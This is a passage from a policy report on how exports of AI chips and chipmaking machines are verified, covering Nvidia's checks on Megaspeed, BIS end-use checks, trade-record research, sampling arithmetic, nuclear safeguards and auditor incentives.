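| Infers that the remaining chips are there too | Depends on how many chips the inspector checked and who chose them | The customer may show only the chips it still has |

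Nvidia's November statement covered every chip its partners had shipped to Megaspeed. To support it, Nvidia would have needed to match each chip's serial number within a short period. Judging by how many chips its teams saw in the data centres, it must have relied on the warehouse visits or on inference for most of the Blackwell chips. Nvidia has not published a breakdown.

A supplier also has to decide how many missing items should raise an alarm. Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated up to 50 unlocated Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips would be less than 0.04% of Megaspeed's imports, and an inventory that large will contain some clerical errors. But they would be worth over $2 million at the average value in the November customs records, about $45,000 each. A smuggler who knew the threshold could take 50 chips from each of several sites.

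Even an accurate count shows only which chips were present on the day of the visit. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had used smuggled Blackwell chips. The smugglers installed the chips in data centres in permitted countries, waited for server companies to inspect them, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The report relied on unnamed sources, and Nvidia called such claims "far-fetched", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. If the account is right, the inspectors' reports were accurate when they wrote them, and a second, unannounced visit would have been the obvious way to detect that the chips had been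 removed.

Nvidia was also poorly placed to inspect Megaspeed impartially, because Megaspeed was its largest customer in Southeast Asia. In 2025 Teter asked BIS enforcement officials about their investigation of Megaspeed and told Megaspeed's lawyer about those conversations. They reportedly replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation, so he may have had little to pass on. Teter told the committees that he acted in Nvidia's interests. That is a general counsel's job, but someone doing it is poorly suited to gather evidence against a customer for the government.

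### Dummy servers and false labels

A dishonest customer can prepare for an inspection. In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against three people linked to the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder. Prosecutors allege that they conspired to use a pass-through company and false documents to send servers with controlled AI chips to China. They also allegedly set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors, according to the department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

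The Straits Times puts the value of the technology in the alleged scheme at about $2.5 billion, while Warren's letter refers to about $510 million in diverted servers. One of the three has pleaded guilty, and the charges against the other two remain allegations.

If the allegation about dummy servers is true, an inspector could have counted the expected number of servers in the right building without learning where the real ones were. Checking serial numbers would help only if the inspector could trust the labels. In another case, smugglers allegedly relabelled Nvidia hardware and falsified its documents, according to Tom's Hardware. Someone who can relabel a server can also copy a genuine serial number onto an empty case.

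An inspector can make this much harder by turning the server on and reading each chip's identity electronically. The best test checks for a secret key that the maker built into the chip, because copying a label does not copy the key. Electronic checks take time and the customer's cooperation, and the chips have to be unboxed. In a large warehouse, the inspector could choose boxes at random, have them opened in front of witnesses and test the contents.

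### Checking a chip's location with software

Teter told the committees that Nvidia's products have no "inherent tracking mechanism". He compared them to Dell laptops and Toyota trucks, whose makers do not know where each one ends up. According to IANS, Huang told the Senate a day later that Nvidia had deployed technology to help detect chip smuggling. Both statements can be true if the technology is software separate from the chip, which the owner would have to install and keep connected.

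Software can estimate a chip's location from how quickly the chip answers a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai are roughly 3,700 kilometres apart, so a server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 37 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shanghai. A reply within 5 milliseconds would prove that whatever answered was within 500 kilometres. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of distance, because congestion or a roundabout cable route can also delay a reply from a nearby chip.

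The owner can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light. A smuggler could leave another computer in Malaysia to answer for the missing chip, so each reply has to carry a signature that only that chip can produce. The checking servers also have to be close enough to the data centre for reply times to distinguish a permitted country from a forbidden one, which is difficult near a border.

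If Megaspeed had agreed to run it, the method would have helped with the installed chips but not with those still in boxes, because a chip without power cannot respond. A missing response would have been as ambiguous as a lost connection to a lithography machine. It would also have been far more common, since customers often keep chips in storage, while ASML's EUV machines run almost all the time. Nvidia could reduce the ambiguity by requiring customers to turn on each chip within a set period after delivery and to explain any that fail to respond.

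Locating a chip does not show who is using it. At many of its Southeast Asian sites, Megaspeed rents Nvidia computing power to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which can use the chips over the internet without moving any hardware. Nvidia says this is a permitted cloud service. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the committee, named remote access alongside smuggling as a way around the controls. To check remote use, an inspector would need to see the data centre's customer records and logs as well as its chips.

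### How chips differ from lithography machines

Almost every practical feature of an EUV machine makes it easier to track than an Nvidia chip, so Nvidia's difficulties do not show that ASML has lost track of any machines.

| | AI chips | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 136,000 imported by Megaspeed alone | 340 ever made |
| Size | One person can carry several | About 180 tonnes each |
| Price | About $45,000 for a GB300, by customs value | Up to nearly $400 million |
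| Route to the user | Mostly through distributors and server makers | Directly from ASML, whose engineers install the machine |
| Resale | An active black market, with buyers paying a premium | Very few possible buyers |
| Dependence on the maker | The owner can install and run them without the maker's engineers | Constant need for parts and specialists |
| Use from another country | Easy over the internet | The wafers have to be in the fab |

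A supplier's promise is easier to verify when it covers fewer items. Nvidia could attribute 50 missing chips to clerical errors, but ASML would have to explain even one missing EUV machine. ASML could also check every machine's serial number in a few weeks of visits. An inspector checking chips has to accept some uncertainty or examine a very large sample.

The customer's dependence on the maker matters even more. Nvidia learned about Megaspeed's chips by asking for access, and Megaspeed could refuse and the chips already in its racks would keep working. ASML gets regular access to EUV machines because they need its engineers, so refusing access would harm the customer far more.

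The comparison is less reassuring for ASML's other products. An old DUV machine resold by a broker and maintained by an independent engineer is hard to track for some of the same reasons as a chip sold through a distributor, and nearly all of those reasons apply to spare parts. To find out whether any EUV parts were missing, an inspector would need to open crates in customers' spare-parts stores as well as visit their running machines.

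## Government inspections, trade data and sampling

Government inspectors do not need the customer's business, so they avoid the conflict of interest that weakened Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends officials abroad to look for exported goods at the buyer's premises, which it calls an end-use check. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year. In 1,786 of them, officials looked for goods already shipped. The other 54 took place before shipment, to find out whether the buyer was reliable.

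### How an end-use check works

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which concerns the controls on Russia and Belarus, describes how a check works. A specialist at BIS searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for a risky shipment and proposes a check. The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and officials arrange a date through the US embassy. An export control officer visits the site, looks for the item and collects evidence such as photographs. The specialist then recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

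"Favourable" means that the buyer has the item and is using it as the rules require. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or could not be found. The specialist should put the company on an internal watch list after an unfavourable or unverified check, and should also open a preliminary investigation if the check was unfavourable.

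The inspector general's auditors found serious problems with how BIS chose what to check in the 2022 and 2023 financial years. Most of the eight specialists did not know about BIS's targeting guidelines or did not use them. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. They worked through millions of shipping records mostly by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack.

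BIS also kept poor records of what its officers had seen. Of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the central system. For seven checks, the specialists could not find any documents, not even the officer's own report.

BIS defended the checks by pointing out that officers rated almost 20% of those related to Russia and Belarus either unfavourable (38 of 676) or unverified (94). This is reasonable evidence that the specialists could find suspicious buyers. But they had deliberately picked shipments that looked risky, so the result does not mean that a fifth of all such exports were diverted.

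### How many officers there are

BIS had 11 export control officers abroad during the period the auditors examined, and 12 in June 2025, according to Axios (2025). In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of BIS, Kessler (2026) reported 25 "enforcement officials" overseas and asked for money to raise the number to 65. The 25 may include staff with other jobs, so the number of export control officers has not necessarily doubled.

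Export control officers did roughly 1,620 checks in the 2025 financial year, about 88% of the total. If there were 12 officers all year, each averaged about 135 checks, or between two and three a week, on top of travel between countries. An officer working at that pace can find a machine and read its serial number, but has little time to work out what a fab makes with it.

Other American officials do the remaining checks, including some from the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned in a report on firearms exports that BIS had no guidance on separating the potentially conflicting duties of promoting exports and checking them.

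### What China's consent means in practice

American officers need Beijing's permission to visit a site in China, and the Chinese commerce ministry has often used this power to limit their checks. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former senior Commerce Department official, said the ministry sometimes gave officers only half a day to complete a check, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2022). The South China Morning Post reported that the ministry also denied or postponed visits, citing Covid-19 rules or scheduling conflicts.

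In October 2022 BIS began to penalise companies when their government blocked a check. If a check did not take place within 60 days of the request, BIS would start adding the company to its Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm. After another 60 days it would start moving the company to the Entity List, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. This gave Chinese companies good reason to press their own ministry to allow the checks.

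The policy worked, at least at first. Kevin Kurland, a BIS official, said China had not allowed a check for more than two years before the change, and that BIS completed over 130 in the following year (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024)). Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said in December 2022 that the ministry had become more forthcoming, but that he had seen such changes of attitude before (*BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022)).

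The table shows how many post-shipment checks BIS approved for China and Hong Kong combined. The figures come from a second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), and the last column is calculated from these figures.

| Financial year | Checks approved | Exports | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
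| 2020 | 84 | 1,565,597 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2,067,020 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2,023,405 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1,907,162 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1,786,369 | 10,300 |

If Kurland was right, nearly all of the 146 checks approved in 2021 and 2022 must have been in Hong Kong or not gone ahead at the time. The last column also makes coverage look worse than it is, because most American exports are outside BIS's authority or, like farm products, pose little risk. BIS raised this objection when the auditors made a similar comparison for Russia. The share of *controlled* shipments that BIS checks would be much more useful, but nobody has published it.

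The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but specialists had not submitted the results to a supervisor on time, and half of these had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS had not added the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks to its watch list. Its managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case software cannot send reminders. BIS accepted both recommendations. It rejected the finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate, on the grounds that end-use checks are only one part of that enforcement.

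### What a check could find in a Chinese fab

Advance notice weakens inspections of lithography machines less than inspections of chips. A company with two weeks' warning can borrow a rack of servers, but it can't easily borrow an immersion machine with the right serial number. A short visit should therefore reveal whether a fab still has its machine, provided the officer sees it and reads the serial numbers on its main modules.

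Advance notice is a much bigger problem when BIS wants to know how a fab uses its machines. A fab suspected of making 7-nanometre chips could run a 28-nanometre product on the day of the visit and put the 7-nanometre wafers in storage. To catch this, an officer would need several months of production records and an engineer who could interpret them.

Under a programme for "validated end-users", approved Chinese fabs could receive American chipmaking equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. In 2008, GAO recommended suspending the programme until the US and China had agreed on how American officials would review the sites. The Commerce Department replied that it could rely on a 2004 agreement with China. That agreement is secret, and the department's own procedures for the reviews were still in draft.

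In September 2025 BIS revoked such authorisations for fabs in China. Korean- and Taiwanese-owned fabs there now need licences, and BIS says it controls their capacity and technology level. An officer could confirm compliance with those limits only by visiting the fab, which also requires China's consent.

BIS can check only goods that fall under American rules, and exclusions for the Netherlands exempt some ASML machines from those rules. So even if China allowed every visit BIS asked for, American officers might have no legal basis for inspecting a particular ASML DUV machine.

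### What Dutch and Japanese authorities do after export

The Dutch and Japanese governments mainly check exporters at home. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, exporters must keep their records for at least five years, and national officials can demand information about a transaction and enter the premises of the companies involved. Dutch officials could therefore go through ASML's files in Veldhoven at short notice, but they have no such power in a fab in Shanghai or Taiwan.

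Japan's trade ministry, METI, can also demand reports from exporters and inspect their offices. Once a machine is abroad, METI depends largely on the exporter to make the buyer keep its promises.

Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government appears to publish an annual count of visits to foreign buyers comparable to the American one. They may make some visits without disclosing them, but almost all the public evidence of what happens to a Dutch or Japanese machine after delivery comes from the company that sold it.

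### What outsiders have found in trade records

Researchers without the power to inspect can still search customs data, public tenders and company registers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit trade, used all three in a September 2026 study of how restricted Nvidia chips reach China.

C4ADS first searched contracts that Chinese universities and research institutes signed between July 2025 and January 2026. It found at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, often as part of much larger orders from several suppliers. It then used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Finally, it searched corporate records for Megaspeed's owners and found possible ties to China.

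An earlier C4ADS fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), gives details of individual purchases, though the evidence varies in strength. A state-owned telecommunications institute signed a contract for four A100 chips, which the United States has restricted since October 2022. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800 chips and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but it had only published a tender and not yet chosen a supplier. Peking University had a contract for networking hardware, and Minzu University had one for a facial recognition server.

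A contract shows that a Chinese buyer expected to receive a restricted chip, but not when the chip entered China. Nvidia could lawfully sell the A100 there until October 2022 and designed the A800 for the Chinese market, so some of these chips could have been imported legally before they were restricted. To prove a violation, an investigator would need serial numbers or a shipping record.

Trade records come closer to proving diversion because they show goods crossing a border after the controls took effect. But they depend on what the shipper wrote, so a server declared as "computer parts" would not appear in a search for Nvidia products. One consignment that passed through two countries could also appear twice.

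C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents named. The gap is probably large. At $30,000 a chip, C4ADS's contracts and shipments together would cover only about 500 chips, whereas the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power based on one of Nvidia's chips, so Epoch AI's figure is not an exact count of chips.

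Other researchers have used similar methods on a larger scale. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in buying Nvidia chips. In earlier work with the New York Times, C4ADS searched over 100,000 procurement documents and found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips from Taiwan. These studies each found that restricted chips keep reaching China, but they are not fully independent, because C4ADS used WireScreen's data to identify some of the owners in its fact sheet.

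Public records are also likely to become less useful. Once Chinese buyers know that foreigners read their tenders, they can leave out the product name or stop publishing. The best-known routes may also close. In November 2026 BIS announced that advanced chips would need a licence for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)). Malaysia is the only one of C4ADS's three transit countries that the rule adds.

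The same methods would work differently for lithography machines. A complete EUV machine is so expensive that it would stand out in import statistics if declared honestly, but a smuggler would not declare it honestly. Parts would be easier to hide among thousands of lawful shipments of DUV parts. Company registers could be the most useful source for DUV machines, because they can show that a fab has changed owners even when its machines have not moved.

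### What satellites can see

A satellite image can't show which machines are inside a fab. The sharpest commercial images show details about 30 centimetres across, which would be enough to make out a lithography machine outdoors, but the fab's roof hides it. Measuring the fab's heat doesn't help much either. An EUV machine uses more than a megawatt of electricity, but a large fab can use a hundred megawatts or more, and its cooling equipment releases the heat from all the machines together.

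Satellites are better at finding buildings. They can show that a company is building a fab it has not announced, how large the fab is and when its power lines and cooling towers are ready. An image taken at the right moment might show large crates arriving. Inspectors could use these images to decide where to request a visit, including at fabs they would not otherwise know about.

### How many machines to inspect

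Inspectors with limited time can check machines at random instead of visiting all of them. Suppose a toolmaker's register lists N machines, d of them are missing, and inspectors visit n chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one missing machine is

1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible sample. The top counts the samples that happen to include only machines that are still in place, so the fraction is the chance of missing the problem altogether.

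With one machine missing, the formula simplifies to n/N. ASML reports 314 EUV machines in operation. To have a 95% chance of finding a single missing one, inspectors would have to visit at least 299. Sampling would save 15 visits, so they might as well check every machine.

Inspectors can visit far fewer machines if they only need to detect a larger loss. Suppose 10 machines are missing from a fleet of 1,000. If inspectors visit a random quarter of the fleet, each missing machine has about a three-in-four chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is about 6% (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). Visiting slightly more than a quarter raises the chance of detecting the loss to 95%.

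| Items on the list | Missing | Random inspections for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 314 | 1 | 299 | 95% |
| 314 | 3 | 198 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 | 3% |
| 136,000 | 50 | About 7,900 | 6% |

In the third and fourth rows, 1% of each fleet is missing. The fleet in the fourth row is ten times larger but needs only 36 more inspections, which is why sampling suits large fleets. The last row uses the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the 50 missing chips that Nvidia's general counsel indicated he might have tolerated. Finding a loss that small would require testing thousands of chips.

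If inspectors visit 258 of 1,000 machines and find all 258, they can be 95% confident that fewer than ten of the 1,000 are missing, but they can't conclude that none are.

The number of inspections need not be the main obstacle to checking for missing DUV machines in China. BIS approved 174 checks there and in Hong Kong in 2024. If officers had used all of them on a random sample from a fleet of 1,000 machines with ten missing, they would have had about an 85% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. But they would also have needed a complete list of the machines, legal authority over them and China's permission for every visit.

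The formula also assumes that inspectors choose the machines, see every machine they choose and recognise when one is missing. A fab might show them a different machine with a false nameplate. If this worked half the time, even a full count would have only a 50% chance of exposing a single missing machine. Refusals are even more damaging, because inspectors who replace a fab that turns them away with one that lets them in may drop the machines they most need to see from the sample. They should therefore report every machine they are refused access to as unverified.

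An officer is more likely to catch a violator by following up a suspicious shipment than by visiting an address at random, but only random checks can show how common violations are. BIS does not appear to have a programme of random checks. It could select perhaps one in ten of its visits at random and compare the results with those of its targeted visits.

None of this helps with a machine that was never on the list. If ASML's register left out a 341st EUV machine, the sample could not include it, even if inspectors visited all the others.

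### How nuclear inspectors learned to look for what was missing

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. From the 1970s, most of these countries accepted a system in which each government declares its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declaration.

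The central method of nuclear safeguards is material accounting. Inspectors take the opening stock at a plant, add what came in or was produced, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. The calculation is similar to the one for machines shipped, operating and dismantled, but nuclear material is harder to count. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its figures could be off by 10 kilograms without any theft, which is more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

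Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor items between visits. If a container's seal is intact and the cameras show that nobody has touched the container, inspectors do not have to measure its contents again. When there are too many items to measure them all, inspectors check a sample, using the same kind of arithmetic as above.

Iraq showed how little inspections of declared material could reveal about undeclared activity. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre near Baghdad and accounted for the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. Iraq's declaration was mostly correct, but it left out a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Part of that programme was in other buildings at Tuwaitha, to which the inspectors had no routine access. The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council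 gave inspectors the right to go anywhere.

The IAEA soon tested whether a declaration was complete. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and their chemistry suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. When the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites that might hold waste from the separation, North Korea refused. The inspectors had strong evidence that the declaration was false, but they had not found the missing plutonium.

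In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and access in countries that accept it. Governments have to report nuclear-related activities, such as making parts for enrichment centrifuges, and exports of specified equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit other locations at 24 hours' notice, or buildings on a site they are already visiting at two hours' notice. They wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material, and they study satellite images and trade data to decide where to look. A C4ADS study of chip shipments would also help an inspector decide where to look.

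Some of these methods would also work for lithography machines. Inspectors could seal the main modules of the 26 retired EUV machines and then check only the seals on later visits. Sealing is less suitable for a running machine because engineers have to open it for maintenance.

The comparison also fails because enriching uranium or separating plutonium leaves distinctive particles that inspectors can find years later, while a lithography machine leaves no comparable trace after it is removed from a building. Enrichment is also rare enough that any undeclared plant is alarming, but chip fabs are common, and an immersion machine does much the same work in a lawful process as in a forbidden one.

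Access is the biggest difference. Countries have agreed by treaty to accept nuclear inspectors from an international body. China has made no such agreement about chipmaking equipment, and the governments asking to inspect its fabs are the ones restricting its purchases. Inspectors could confirm ASML's list by visiting EUV machines in friendly countries, but any machine missing from the list would most likely be in China, where they have no right to search for it.

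## What research on self-reporting and auditing shows

Inspectors who cannot search for a missing machine depend on the toolmaker to admit that it is missing. Economists have worked out when a company benefits from reporting its own violations, and researchers in India have tested what makes auditors report truthfully. None of this work concerns chipmaking equipment, but it helps show what a government would need to add to a toolmaker's register before relying on it.

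### When a company gains by confessing

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, set out the basic theory. A violator who confesses pays a certain penalty, r. A violator who stays silent pays a larger penalty, s, but only if the authorities find out, which happens with probability p. Silence therefore costs p × s on average, and a violator who cares only about that average confesses when

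r ≤ p × s

Under the penalty guidelines of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), for example, the starting penalty for an especially serious case the size of Applied Materials' is up to $252.5 million, or up to half that if the company reports itself. Suppose a company expects the relevant maximum whether or not it reports itself.

| Chance that the authorities find out | Average cost of staying silent | Cost of confessing | Cheaper choice |
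|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25 million | $126 million | Silence |
| 25% | $63 million | $126 million | Silence |
| 50% | $126 million | $126 million | No difference |
| 75% | $189 million | $126 million | Confession |

A company that puts its chance of getting caught at 10% would confess only if BIS cut the penalty to about $25 million. That reduction would bring in confessions without deterring anyone, because the company's expected loss would be $25 million whether or not it confessed. Applied had feared losing several times that much in revenue every year. Stronger deterrence requires a bigger penalty, which the law caps, or a better chance of detection.

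In the model, the authority saves money because it does not have to investigate anyone who has confessed. It still has to check those who report nothing wrong, since the threat of a check persuades violators to come forward. The checks also have to be reliable, because if inspectors miss half of the violations in the cases they check, the average penalty for not reporting falls by half.

In practice, a toolmaker that confesses risks not only a fine but also the loss of a customer or an export licence, or a fall in its share price, which makes silence more attractive. But most self-disclosures bring no fine, so reporting a minor mistake can be worthwhile even when detection is unlikely. Kaplow and Shavell also point out that some violators do not know they have broken a rule. A lower fine for confessing could not have made Applied, for example, report shipments that it believed were legal.

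The chance of detection also depends on the item. If a complete EUV machine disappeared, its owner, the movers and ASML's engineers would probably all know, and inspectors could count the remaining machines within weeks, so ASML would have good reason to disclose the loss early. But a spare mirror missing from a customer's storeroom might never be discovered. The absence of reported losses from ASML is therefore stronger evidence that no machines are missing than that no parts are.

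Companies may also have more reason to report their own violations now if they expect more checks later. Salehi (2026), in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*, discusses the Commerce Department audit of export controls on China and argues that such findings often lead agencies to tighten enforcement.

Employees often know about a violation before their managers do. Angelucci and Han extend the theory to employees and find that lenient treatment for those who confess can strengthen deterrence without more frequent audits. If employees care only about the average penalty, a full amnesty works best. Under an amnesty, a toolmaker's service engineer who had helped move a machine illegally could report it without fear of punishment, but might still worry about losing the job.

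### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Self-reporting works better if someone checks the reports, but companies usually choose and pay the checker. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor and submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Before a later reform, factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although proper sampling and analysis at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

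*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the state regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules for two years. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

The researchers assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random. A central fund paid auditors 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund tied pay to accuracy, paying the least accurate quarter of auditors 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

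Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Random assignment and central payment |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
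| Repeat readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the reform changed how auditors behaved rather than just replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also made the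 estimated fall larger. Capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, but reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the money mattered. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that over a longer period the people repeating the readings might have started colluding with the auditors.

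More frequent inspection helped less in a separate experiment in Gujarat, in which the same researchers had the regulator make extra visits to randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly, apparently because few of the extra visits went to the worst polluters.

### How far this applies to export controls

The conflict of interest in Gujarat also exists in export control. Megaspeed is paying for the census of its own chips, and the audits that BIS ordered at Applied Materials are internal. But excess pollution is much more common than missing lithography machines. More than 40% of the repeat readings at plants under the old rules exceeded the limit, so an auditor who invented clean results was likely to get caught. An auditor who certified ASML's 314 operating EUV machines without visiting any would probably be right about nearly all of them, so paying auditors for accuracy would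 reward them even if they skipped the inspections.

A regulator could solve this by asking for details that an auditor can get only by visiting, such as the serial numbers of the main modules, and then repeating some of those readings. It could also give the auditor a list with three false serial numbers, and fail an auditor who reported no discrepancies. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal for this kind of test, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something at random to see whether the inspector reports it.

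Repeating 20% of the checks would test the auditors well, but if one EUV machine were missing, a sample that small would probably not include it.

The Gujarat regulator also had legal power over every plant and could have its electricity cut off. Neither the Dutch nor the American government has such power over a fab in Shanghai. A factory owner in Gujarat wanted a cheap certificate, whereas a fab hiding a machine might have the Chinese state's support. Paying Chinese auditors from a central fund would not protect them from pressure by the authorities.

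The findings therefore apply best to ASML's records in the Netherlands and to EUV machines in friendly countries, where governments can choose the auditors and send others to repeat the audits. They apply less well to DUV machines in China.

### Making a toolmaker's register auditable

The Gujarat results bear on who should choose the auditor. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that importers of certain goods be required to hire private auditors accredited and overseen by BIS. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that no such accreditation system exists yet. The proposal would give BIS many more inspectors than it can employ, and competition might produce cheaper methods. But Gujarat's old system failed even though its auditors also needed official certification and could lose it for filing false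 reports. BIS could reduce the risk of a similar failure by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on the companies.

Toolmakers and fabs would have reasonable objections to outside auditors. Few outsiders can recognise the modules of an EUV machine, and many of those who can have worked for ASML or may want to. A chipmaker would also have to admit an auditor who might visit its competitor next. Assigning an auditor to one company for several years would limit how many people see its secrets, but it would also give the auditor and the company time to become friendly. Cost is a weaker objection for EUV machines. Even at $20,000 a visit, auditors could see all 314 for about $6.3 million, less than 2% of the price of one of ASML's newest machines. Checking thousands of older machines would cost far more.

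An independent auditor also needs independent information. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) makes this point about end-use certificates, in which the buyer promises to use the goods lawfully. A buyer who plans to divert them will sign anyway. Similarly, an auditor who works from a spreadsheet ASML prepared can check little more than whether the spreadsheet is consistent. The auditor should get connection logs directly from the fabs and delivery records directly from Zeiss.

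Trade secrets are again the main obstacle. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of checking that no one has tampered with chips during production. They suggest neutral verification bodies and privacy-protecting ways to share data. A neutral body could hold the list of machines and tell governments only whether the count was right, but it would also become an attractive target for spies.

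ASML could let a regulator detect changes to its entries without showing them to anyone in advance. Each month, it would combine each entry with its own long random number and run the result through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. It would give the regulator only the fingerprints. When the regulator picked an entry to check, ASML would hand over the entry and its random number, and the regulator would recalculate the fingerprint. If ASML had changed even one digit of the address, the fingerprints would not match. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the American AI safety institute MIRI, applies the same principle of random checks on records fixed beforehand to records of what AI chips have computed.

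This would be cheap and reveal very little, so it is the hardest of these measures to object to. ASML could still correct honest mistakes by adding a new, dated entry. But fingerprints would not expose an entry that was false from the start, or a machine that ASML never recorded.

The inspector also has to be sure that the machine on the floor is the one in the entry. This is easier with chips. According to nacicankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, TSMC very probably has a record of every AI chip it has made, with an identifier burned permanently into the silicon. But someone can unscrew a machine's nameplate, so a toolmaker would need to put permanent identifiers on the main modules.

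For spot checks, the regulator should choose which machines to check and give little notice. Avellar and Grunewald propose asking owners of AI chips to send randomly chosen ones to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. EUV machines are too large to send, so live video inspection, another of their methods, would suit them better. An inspector would tell the fab's staff where to point the camera and ask them to hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI-generated video could deceive the inspector, and they rate the method below an in-person visit. A fab might also object to a camera in its cleanroom, although the inspector could limit the view to the serial numbers.

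Some owners will refuse to be audited. In each year of the Gujarat experiment, roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit, although the regulator could legally close them for failing to submit one. Under the old rules, the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to submit audits, which supports reporting the compliance of every owner who refuses as unverified.

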